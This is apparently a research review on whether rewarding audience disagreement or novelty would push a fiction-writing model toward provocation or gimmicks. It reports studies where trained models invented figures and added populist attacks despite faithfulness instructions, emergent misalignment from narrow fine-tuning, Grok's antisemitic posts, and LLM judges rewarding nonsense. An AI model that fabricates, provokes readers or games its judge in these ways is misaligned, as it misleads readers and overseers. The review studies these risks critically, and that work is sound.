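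The researchers suspect that replies partly explain this. Users' favourites and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies hardly matched them at all, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People often reply to object, yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. Users who argue with a post may therefore see more posts they disagree with.

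This explanation needs more testing, and Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the mechanism causally. The personal engagement data consisted of only 961 events from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies if that share applies to these events. X's algorithm also favoured posts expressing conformity to rules, security and tradition, and moved down posts about caring and dependability. The favoured values aren't obviously those of provocateurs, so "divisive" is at best a partial description of what the algorithm selected.

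### Whether people learn to write angrier posts

A writing model is more like the people who adjust their posts to the response they get than like the feed itself. Those people have a reason to attack opponents. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared, and that being about opponents predicted sharing much more strongly than emotional language did. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish whether anyone changes their writing as a result.

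*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested this using the tweet histories of 7,331 people, which contained 12.7 million tweets. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, and the rest about an airline passenger's forced removal from a plane. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to detect moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then asked whether likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage the next.

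If a person's outrage drew twice as much feedback as before, the model predicted only 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. The estimate accounts for how much the person tweeted, their number of followers, and the feedback on their other tweets. The link was weaker for people who had tweeted for longer, perhaps because they had already adapted. For negative language in general, the link was weaker in one group and absent in the other.

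Tweet histories can't show that feedback caused the change, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through a feed, then made 30 choices between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants increasingly chose them. Those who had scrolled through an outraged feed were already more likely to pick the outraged tweet on their first choice.

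The second experiment rewarded whichever style matched the feed a participant had seen. Those with a neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them. So people learned whichever style got more likes, even when it wasn't outrage, which makes the choice of reward more important. The task was artificial, though, because participants picked from ready-made tweets and had little reason to care about anything except likes.

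### Facebook's 2018 change

From 2017, Facebook's algorithm gave emoji reactions such as Love, Haha and Angry five times the value of a like, according to internal documents described in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage?* reports that an employee asked on an internal message board whether the weighting would lead to more controversial and less agreeable content.

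In January 2018 Facebook announced a broader change to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". According to an internal document reported by CBS News, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare five, and a comment 15. A post with 10 likes and 10 comments would therefore score 160, even if every comment were a complaint, while a post with 100 likes and no comments would score 100. Users who commented to express dissatisfaction didn't know that the algorithm counted their comments as meaningful engagement and would show them similar posts later.

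Facebook's own researchers concluded that giving weight to reshares in ranking made angry voices more prominent. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. Congress (2021) included in a hearing record.

They also heard from political parties, whose staff write posts professionally and watch the results. Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an April 2019 document in which European politicians complained that the new algorithm had changed politics for the worse and Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, according to Facebook's internal research. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform, according to the Wall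 Street Journal. Polskie Radio cites an NBC News report in which a Facebook employee said extremist parties in various countries had celebrated the rewards for their "provocation strategies".

If these accounts are right, the parties' response was much larger than the 2–3% that Brady and colleagues estimated for ordinary users. That would make sense, because a campaign team tries to maximise its reach and can change its whole output at once. But the public accounts are second- or third-hand, and a party that has decided to attack its opponents has an obvious reason to blame Facebook. Polish politics was also highly polarised in 2019 over welfare, the European Union and LGBT rights, and nobody had a comparable group of parties whose feeds had stayed the same.

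"Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a Facebook spokesperson told Fox Business in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, pointing to research showing that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. But the parties had made a weaker claim, since an algorithm can make posts more negative without being the source of political division.

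Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes outside researchers who concluded that the change possibly doubled the total shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. The researchers said it was difficult to be sure of the cause. Their finding is about reach and doesn't show that feeds became more negative.

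The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a better objection to the idea that Facebook simply rewarded anger. Users clicked Love about 25 to 30 times as often as Angry, so the fivefold weight on emojis mostly promoted posts that people loved. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show what happened to posts that drew a lot of Angry clicks, each of which still earned five points, and it leaves out the 15 points for a hostile comment. Facebook later cut the weight of Angry to zero, but a partisan post could still collect Love from its own side.

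### Experiments on users' attitudes

Some of the best-known experiments on feeds seem to provide contrary evidence. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. The content changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a related experiment that reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources. This also reduced their exposure to uncivil posts and to sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, but the study did not find that like-minded sources were polarising.

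Unlike the Twitter audit, these experiments tested whether a feed changes its users' politics. A feed can show angrier posts without doing that. The main concern with a creative model is what it writes, so a reward that teaches it to pad stories with insults has failed even if no reader's opinions change.

The Meta experiments also changed some users' feeds while everyone else kept writing for the usual algorithm. Milli and colleagues point out that this design can't detect effects that arise because ranking changes what people produce. The political parties had complained about that kind of effect.

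A later experiment suggests another reason why switching off an algorithm might do little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and people kept following such accounts after leaving the algorithm. The researchers caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ in other ways from those who hadn't.

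Neither switch measurably changed affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent experiment on X, by Piccardi and co-authors, that did change it by using a browser extension to move posts with partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. The difference could be due to the size of the change, because switching between X's two feeds alters many things besides hostility, while the extension's re-ranking targeted hostility directly.

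Moving hostile posts down also didn't reduce how much users liked and shared posts, according to Milli and colleagues' summary of Piccardi and co-authors' work. Northwestern University (2026) describes a similar result. Its researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a "diversified extremity" feed, which moved constructive dialogue up and moved very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic down. They analysed roughly 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The diversified feed cut exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. These results suggest that a platform can remove a good deal of provocation without losing much that its users care about, and that engagement ranking had been selecting unnecessary hostility, perhaps because the score didn't penalise it.

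### How closely a feed resembles a variance reward

Engagement scores count reactions but don't measure how much they differ. For example, suppose 100 people see each of three posts, react with one click, and would rate each post from 1 to 10. The last three columns give R = mean + w × SD.

| Post | Clicks | Ratings | Facebook points | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 100 Like | all 7 | 100 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
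| Beloved | 100 Love | all 10 | 500 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Divisive | 50 Love, 50 Angry | half 10, half 1 | 500 | 7.75 | 10 | 14.5 |

In this example, Facebook's early weights give the beloved and divisive posts the same score, as does a variance reward with w = 1. With a smaller w, the variance reward is harsher on the divisive post than Facebook was, because low ratings still count against it, whereas an Angry click never lowered a post's score. If the angry half also leave a comment each, the divisive post's Facebook score rises to 1,250, above the beloved post's. The match at w = 1 depends on these invented clicks and ratings, but the example shows that feeds don't give a simple upper or lower bound on the danger of a variance reward. They probably exaggerate it when w is small and may understate it when w is large.

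The feeds also learned mainly from behaviour, whereas human raters in training are usually asked for a judgment. Their ratings are therefore more like the stated preferences in Milli and colleagues' study than like clicks. This would be reassuring if a developer used only the average rating, given how much anger fell in the feed re-ranked by stated preferences. A variance reward uses the same considered ratings but is higher when they are further apart, so some of the benefit of asking would be lost.

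Because a model writes posts instead of selecting them, rewarding engagement could make it either more or less provocative than a feed. A feed can promote only as much anger as people post, while a model can produce as much as the reward favors. Training also applies the reward far more consistently than an audience does. The users Brady and colleagues studied had their own opinions, received likes irregularly, and hardly changed from one day to the next. Training adjusts a model's probabilities after every batch, which makes the model more like a campaign team told only to raise its score. On the other hand, a platform picks from an enormous supply that always includes some extreme posts. A model starts from habits that may be inoffensive, and a drift penalty can keep it near them. Experiments that train language models on audience choices are better evidence than any feed of how such rewards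 change a model's writing.

The comparison is probably weakest on subject matter. Political tweets accounted for the largest increases in anger, and users liked the algorithm's selection of them less. Users still valued the feed slightly more overall, which suggests that the algorithm did better with other tweets. Gauthier and colleagues found that on X in 2023, posts from entertainment accounts rose from 42% of the chronological feed to 52% of the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose less, from 22% to 27%, so the algorithm wasn't depending on politics to get reactions.

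Most short stories have no opposing party to attack, and a reader who spends 20 minutes on one has more to judge than a reader who glances at a tweet. None of these studies involved ranking fiction, so we can't learn from them how often a story would divide its readers by artistic means without politics. But a model can put politics into a story on any subject, and the evidence from feeds gives some reason to expect that a variance reward would encourage this. Political hostility reliably draws reactions, and people who write for reactions have learned to use it.

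## Do language models turn divisive or offensive when trained on audience reactions?

No published experiment appears to have trained a writing model to make its readers disagree, though researchers have data they could use to try it. In one collection of chatbot responses, several people rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4, and Wang and colleagues, who built the diffusion reward model, found that 24% of the responses received both low and high ratings. But current training for creative writing aims for approval. *POLARIS* (2026) describes the usual rewards as a standard reward model and, more recently, a score from a language model judge. Researchers don't always check how these rewards affect offensive content. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, for example, does not systematically evaluate safety. The evidence on provocation is therefore indirect, and the closest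 experiment trained models on majority approval.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, training worked as follows:

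1. The model reads one item, such as a biography, and writes two messages about it, with some reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated readers compare the messages. Each reader is GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, playing a character from a short description. One character is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each reader comments on both messages and picks one.
3. Training makes the majority's choice, and the reasoning that led to it, more likely in future. It discards the other message.
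4. In a second version of the method, the model also learns to predict the readers' comments.

El and Zou used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models throughout to stay faithful to the source.

The trained models became somewhat more popular with the simulated readers. Qwen's social media posts gained the most. After the second version of training, they won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's posts. Its sales pitches hardly gained, winning at most 50.5%.

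GPT-4o then checked the test messages for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
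| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The relative changes sound much larger than the absolute ones. El and Zou's headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's 39.8% rise in unsafe encouragement amounts to about four more posts. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell from about 80 posts to about 57.

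"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because the check only flags messages that introduce numbers or quantities the source doesn't contain. It catches a post that changed a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80, but it would miss a false accusation without a number. Neither error necessarily divides readers.

Populist language is the measure closest to provocation. The check searches for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The trained versions gave voters an enemy, as the political tweets in the Twitter audit often did.

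The increase in populism was also one of the more reliable ones. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Both models used more populist language after both versions of training and with both audiences, by between 6% and 25% in relative terms. With the second audience, election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The rise in populism was still modest in absolute terms, and the models already used populist language in about a quarter of their statements before training.

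### What majority approval says about a variance reward

A majority vote doesn't measure how strongly the losing side objects. Suppose all 20 voters would rate a mild campaign statement 7 out of 10, while 12 would rate an attack on the other party 9 and the remaining eight would rate it 2. The attack would win the vote 12 to 8, but its mean rating is 6.2, so the mild statement would score higher under a mean-preference reward. Under a variance reward, the attack would score higher once w exceeds about 0.23. Training on majority choices can therefore push a model toward some divisive messages that training on average ratings would discourage.

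If only nine of the 20 voters liked the attack, El and Zou's method would discard it for losing the vote, but a variance reward would still prefer it to the mild statement at any w above about 0.53. The experiment suggests that a model can become a little more divisive even without a bonus for division. A bonus would probably add to this, but the experiment can't show by how much. It also can't show whether a bonus would produce distinctive writing, because the models were writing short persuasive summaries of a source, which left little room for it.

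The simulated audience is a bigger problem for a variance reward than for a majority vote. Twenty characters played by one model share that model's tendencies, so their disagreement is the model's prediction of how different people would disagree. If that prediction is based mostly on obvious traits such as politics, a variance reward based on these readers would favour partisan writing even more than one based on real readers. El and Zou also caution that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish invented facts, and that simulated readers may prefer text that resembles their own style, which would reward stylistic tricks instead of provocation.

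El and Zou tested one of their sales results on people, but none of their results for campaign statements or social media posts. Thirty-eight participants made 925 choices between sales pitches and preferred those from the trained Llama model 56.2% of the time. The significance test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made about 24 choices and the pitches covered only 49 products, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

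The automated checks agreed fairly well with human labels on 100 examples, but the check for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten messages that people had flagged, so a change from ten posts to 14 is hard to interpret. El and Zou do not report a comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, so the extra training itself, rather than the audience's preferences, could explain some of the change.

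### Whether funnier jokes are more offensive

Jokes are closer to creative writing than campaign statements are, and insults and stereotypes are familiar ways to get a laugh. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated jokes that score as funnier are also more offensive. They took 10,000 set-ups from Reddit's r/Jokes forum and had six open models write five punchlines for each. The set-ups were neutral, but all came from jokes with stereotyped punchlines, so the models probably wrote more stereotypes than they would for an ordinary mix of jokes.

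Dogra and colleagues used a scoring model to predict how well each joke would have done on r/Jokes. When they kept the highest-scoring of the five punchlines for each set-up, stereotyped jokes scored up to 7% higher on average than others, and toxic jokes about 6% higher. For some writing models, the gaps reached 10% and 20% respectively. A general-purpose language model also labelled 81% of the strongly stereotyped jokes "hilarious", compared with 69% of those without stereotypes. Across all the jokes, though, funniness correlated only weakly with stereotypes (0.10) and toxicity (0.21), so a model could score well without being offensive. Mildly toxic jokes were also labelled "hilarious" more often than severely toxic ones (90.5% against 83%).

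Dogra and colleagues didn't train any of the joke-writing models on these scores. El and Zou picked the best-scoring text and then trained on it. Over many rounds of this, a small preference for stereotypes could add up. The scoring model was trained on Reddit users' votes, as were several reward models for fiction. If its preference reflects those votes, a reward for approval alone already slightly favors stereotypes, even without a bonus for disagreement.

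The measurements of offence are not very reliable. A specialised classifier flagged 71% of the models' ordinary punchlines as toxic, while a general-purpose language model flagged 35%. In a separate test on satirical headlines, another language model judged about 82% of the original, serious headlines toxic. It was presumably flagging grim news, so its labels are a poor measure of offence.

That headline test is the only part of the study with human judgments of funniness. The headlines that people found funny contained stereotypes more often than those they didn't:

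| Writing model | Stereotyped, among funny headlines | Stereotyped, among unfunny headlines |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 20.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| Mistral | 23.5% | 15.4% |

All three differences are in the same direction, but they seem to rest on very few headlines. The percentages are consistent with samples of 82 to 99 headlines per model, in which case GPT-4's difference would be between eight stereotyped headlines out of 39 and five out of 55. Toxicity was higher among the funny headlines for two models but lower for the third.

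The drift penalty mainly discourages text that the original model would rarely have written. In the study, stereotyped punchlines were slightly more predictable than others for the three OLMo models, so the penalty would do little to keep those models away from stereotypes. For the other three models, stereotyped punchlines were slightly less predictable, so the penalty would discourage them a bit more.

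Asking the models for inoffensive jokes helped only partly. The share of stereotyped jokes fell from 61% to 52% for one model and from 61% to 44% for another, while toxicity fell by less than two percentage points for both.

At least one other joke-writing system produces very little abuse. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) describes a system that writes humorous captions using theories of how humour works. A toxicity detector scored its captions for seven kinds of harmful content, including insults, threats and obscenity. The average scores added up to 0.023 on one dataset and 0.015 on another. The detector might miss a politely worded stereotype, and nobody trained this system to please or divide an audience. But the result suggests that a model can write jokes without being abusive, and that a good deal depends on how it looks for them.

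### Whether learned provocation spreads

A model that learns to provoke in fiction could carry the habit into other conversations. In a related effect called emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first demonstration. Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, and it began to recommend violence as a way to make quick money and to call for the end of humanity.

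Models with emergent misalignment tend to like art and music that most people dislike. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training a model to express unpopular tastes can also make it misaligned. Woodruff picked some unpopular preferences and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 suggest more. In each training example, a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant gives an unpopular answer. Unlike insecure code, these tastes aren't harmful in themselves, and the prompts used to create the examples never mentioned harmful behaviour. After training on the examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions from the original research on emergent misalignment.

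Woodruff ran several controls to test whether the unpopularity of the preferences caused the misalignment. A model trained on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, gave notably fewer misaligned answers. Training on unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the assistant stated them mildly and explained them at length. The pattern also appeared in a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. However, Woodruff used language models to check that the preferences were unpopular, and their judgments may differ from people's.

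One reader of the post pointed out that the model might have learned to say unpopular things rather than harmful ones, and suggested testing it on opinions that are unpopular but decent. Another replied that the standard questions include requests for advice, and that objectively harmful advice counts as misaligned. A third suspected that the examples portray an edgy character who names a bad band to get a reaction, and proposed training on people who admit their unpopular tastes with some embarrassment, or on a doom metal forum where the unpopular taste is the normal one. Such tests would help separate provocation from sincere minority taste, the distinction that matters most for a variance reward. Woodruff's mild, well-explained answers partly do this, and they are evidence against the idea that only a provocative tone causes the effect.

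Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested a more general explanation, that training on any unusual material may weaken a model's safety training. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples of unpopular taste, following Woodruff's design, and another on 200 harmless answers that mentioned things like manure and stool samples. Of the first copy's 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned, compared with 4.5% for the second. Both rates are close to the 4.0% that another team had found after training on deliberately harmful code.

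This replicates the effect in a third model but doesn't establish its cause. Gupta and colleagues didn't train a copy on popular preferences, so they couldn't check Woodruff's claim about unpopularity. The manure result suggests that a model doesn't need to learn bad taste to show the effect, although such answers also breach good manners. In addition, 282 of the first copy's 1,200 answers failed the coherence check, so the training may have damaged that copy more generally.

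The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. We therefore can't conclude that GPT-4.1, at 15.9%, was more susceptible than Llama, at 5.9%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the phenomenon is less robust than earlier work implied and may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and evaluations.

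Some models also seem far more susceptible than others. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including abuse and discrimination. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data, and measured the change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

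A shift of 0.5 would mean, for example, that a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. The lowest figure may be an artifact of the training method, which changed a smaller part of that model's network than of the others'. Domingues and colleagues chose the most blatant version of each dataset, so training on merely odd tastes would presumably have a smaller effect.

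They found that a single overall rate can hide which kind of harm a model has learned. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A developer who tested a divisive fiction model only on those questions could miss a rise in discrimination.

Woodruff's experiment differs from a variance reward in two ways. The model learned by copying fixed examples, not from scores for readers' reactions, and the tastes it copied were rare rather than divisive. But Woodruff's examples contained nothing offensive, and the trained model still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A variance reward might have the same side effect, at least in some models, even if it worked as intended and favored sincere, unusual writing without insults.

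### Grok's instructions

One reader of Woodruff's post guessed that the most capable example of emergent misalignment was Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In Grok's best-known failure, in July 2025, the Grok bot on X posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. But xAI, which apologised, attributed the posts to a change in the bot's instructions, separate from the underlying language model, rather than to training. The new instructions told the bot that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should reflect the tone of the posts it answered and keep its replies engaging. xAI said the change was live for 16 hours.

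The case involved no reward, so it can't show what one would teach. But it suggests that a widely used model could already write extreme posts and needed only a few sentences of encouragement. Instructions meant to restrain models have been less effective. El and Zou's models invented figures after being told to stay faithful to the facts, and the joke writers kept using stereotypes when asked not to offend. A developer who trained a model with a variance reward probably couldn't stop the resulting provocation just by telling the model not to provoke.

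## Does training for literary effect or novelty produce gimmicks?

A gimmick can raise a story's score without offending anyone. In 2025 several bloggers noticed that much-discussed AI fiction relied on the same few showy devices, and some suspected the models' training was responsible.

### Liquid amber and serpents of smoke

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist's post *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* described the style of stories by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and by an unreleased OpenAI model trained specifically to write fiction. Scott Alexander retells the analysis in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026). The stories were full of what nostalgebraist, borrowing from the poet Allen Ginsberg, called eyeball kicks, which are flashy phrases that impress the reader immediately. In one example, a jar of laughter breaks, and the sound has "pooled on the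 floorboards like liquid amber". In another, a woman finds her shadow "coiled beneath the kitchen table like a serpent made of smoke".

The complaint is that such images recur in story after story, though either might suit a story that needed it. Another writer, Coagulopath, thought R1 was picking from a stock of 20 or 30 generic images, such as shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats. It also kept joining something abstract to something physical, italicising the last word of a sentence and writing "not X but Y". Asking for a different story produced more of the same, and Coagulopath reckoned that anyone could recognise the style after about ten samples.

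In *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, Mills noticed that every piece of DeepSeek's creative writing that went viral was about AI, and concluded that people were more excited by the AI than by the writing.

Alexander assumes that both models learned from raters with little training in judging fiction. He argues that a model that can't handle complex ideas well, but is under strong pressure to please, will learn easy tricks that work on such readers. A few dozen impressive words and a formula for pairing abstract nouns with concrete ones would be enough. He estimates that the result sounds literary for about half a second before the reader sees that it means nothing. Still, he doesn't think R1's images were all that bad, and says they grate mainly when one appears every three sentences.

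Alexander finds the same habits in a Kenyan writer's memories of the national primary-school exam. Pupils learned to open with a proverb and to write "stride" or "amble" instead of "walk", because examiners gave marks for an impressive vocabulary. Alexander thinks people with limited English, writing under pressure for examiners with limited English, arrived at much the same style as the models. If so, the style comes more from the grading than from anything peculiar to language models.

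This is still a guess about two training processes that Alexander didn't observe. In a comment on Mills's blog, Coagulopath suspected that OpenAI had reused the recipe that DeepSeek published for R1. Given the prompt behind OpenAI's showcase story, R1 wrote nearly the same story. Coagulopath added that almost every language model trains on text from ChatGPT, which would spread one model's habits to the rest. The two models may therefore be only one case of a reward producing this style.

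When some readers tire of a stylistic device, a mean-preference reward for it falls immediately, but a variance reward can rise at first. Suppose readers who are new to eyeball kicks rate a typical story 9, and readers who are tired of them rate it 3. When all readers are new to them, the mean and R are both 9. When one reader in ten has tired of them, the mean falls to 8.4, but at w = 1 the SD of 1.8 lifts R to 10.2. When half have tired of them, the mean is 6 and R is back at 9.

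### Whose tricks are cheap?

Alexander generalizes this into an account of taste. He argues that bad taste is overusing the easiest tricks that people naturally like, which come to irritate anyone with long exposure to the form. People with good taste leave them out so that the audience can notice subtler patterns. He considers the "not this but that" sentence a great technique in moderation. A rater who sees one story at a time therefore can't detect its overuse, which is only visible across all the stories.

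The account also condemns things ordinary people enjoy, a weakness Alexander discusses at length. By its standard, rainbow colours, juice and a song about a train are cheap tricks, but his small children love them. He likes ornate buildings with dragons on the roof and gets nothing from houses said to reimagine the house. If artists gave up every cheap trick and then every moderately cheap one, ten geniuses would be left making art for ten connoisseurs. He doubts that the connoisseurs would even get more pleasure from it than his daughter gets from the train song.

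A reward designer therefore can't write a list of gimmicks that holds for every reader. Alexander says that the AI poems that beat human poets in blind contests use rhyme, archaic diction and grand remarks about nature. He has become sensitive to these in poetry but not to their equivalents in architecture, and he doesn't regard his liking for the dragons as a flaw. A reward that penalized whatever experts find gimmicky would take such pleasures away from everyone else, but one based only on newcomers' judgments would probably produce eyeball kicks.

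### Judges that admire nonsense

Developers also use language models as judges, and these may give high ratings more readily than people do. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report published in The Star in March 2026, describes tests of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The models scored each version out of 10 for literary quality, and Heilig repeated the tests many times.

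The models consistently rated nonsense higher than the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. They also gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which included an "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". When Heilig added nonsense to an argument, the models' verdict on it changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

The work had not been peer reviewed at the time, and it covers only one company's models. The Star's report gives no scores and mentions no human raters, so we can't tell from it whether people would have done better. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, said it wasn't clear to him that humans are so different. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT started calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at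 OpenAI had taught the chatbot to recognise them, though it might also have picked them up from what he published. Either way, recognising those phrases wouldn't help it with new nonsense of the same kind.

If GPT-5.4 can be fooled like this, limited capacity can't fully explain why models favor eyeball kicks. Heilig tested how models judge writing, not how they write, but training a model on such a judge's scores would reward it for writing what the judge rates highly. He also warns that such effects can pass from one model version to the next, because AI companies use models to judge one another's output.

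The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested two families of open seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as judges at successive stages of training. Each judge compared 60 very short stories with copies that had the words shuffled. The table shows the share of pairs in which each judge chose the real story.

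| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before post-training | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, fully trained | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, before post-training | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitating example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, fully trained | 40% | 98% |

The trained OLMo-2 judge mostly picked whichever text was labelled A. Zephyr's middle stage chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, with high confidence. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as "unusual", without requiring the text to meet any minimum standard of quality.

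Asking for the "better" story fixed the problem with scrambled words, but it may not fix Heilig's problem, since his judges were already scoring literary quality. His phrases were also built from words that sound literary, unlike the ordinary words in a scrambled story. Even when asked for the "better" story, the small judges picked the right one only 50% to 70% of the time when one of the two stories answered a different prompt.

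### Giving unusual stories more weight

Novelty training tries to correct a real problem, which is that trained models write more predictable stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini studied two model families and used an untrained model from each to measure how surprising each successive word piece was in the other family's stories. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7% to 9% less surprising than those from the untrained one, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, the same training did not raise any model's preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point on the best estimate, although the data allow for an increase of about five points when the two stories differed most.

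Two training methods try to reverse the drift, and both modify direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected text. Chung and colleagues multiply the loss for each pair by one number:

loss = −δ × log σ(m)

Here m measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred story and away from the rejected one, and δ is the preferred story's deviation, its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. Ordinary training treats δ as 1 for every pair. Chung and colleagues rescale the deviations for each prompt so that the smallest is zero and they add up to the number of stories. Four stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would get weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The model would then learn twice as much when the preferred story is the oddest of the four as when it is one of the middle two, and nothing when it is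 the most typical.

Creative Preference Optimization puts a sum of four scores in place of δ. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, calculate them for the preferred response as follows:

- Diversity is its average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the prompt.
- Novelty starts from the average distance in meaning between the words within the response, and measures how far this differs from the figure for the other preferred responses.
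- Surprise is how improbable another language model finds the text.
- Quality is the score from an existing reward model.

Each score runs from 0 to 1 and has its own multiplier, λ, which the designer sets. A λ of zero switches that score off.

Three of these four scores could be high for bad writing. Scrambled text is extremely improbable, and an eyeball kick that pairs an abstract noun with a kitchen table puts distant words side by side. As an invented example, suppose a plain response scores 0.3 for diversity, 0.2 for novelty, 0.2 for surprise and 0.9 for quality, while a baffling one scores 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Without the quality score, the plain response gets a weight of 0.7 and the baffling one 2.6, nearly four times as much. Adding quality with a λ of 1 narrows the gap to 1.6 against 2.8, but the baffling response still counts for more.

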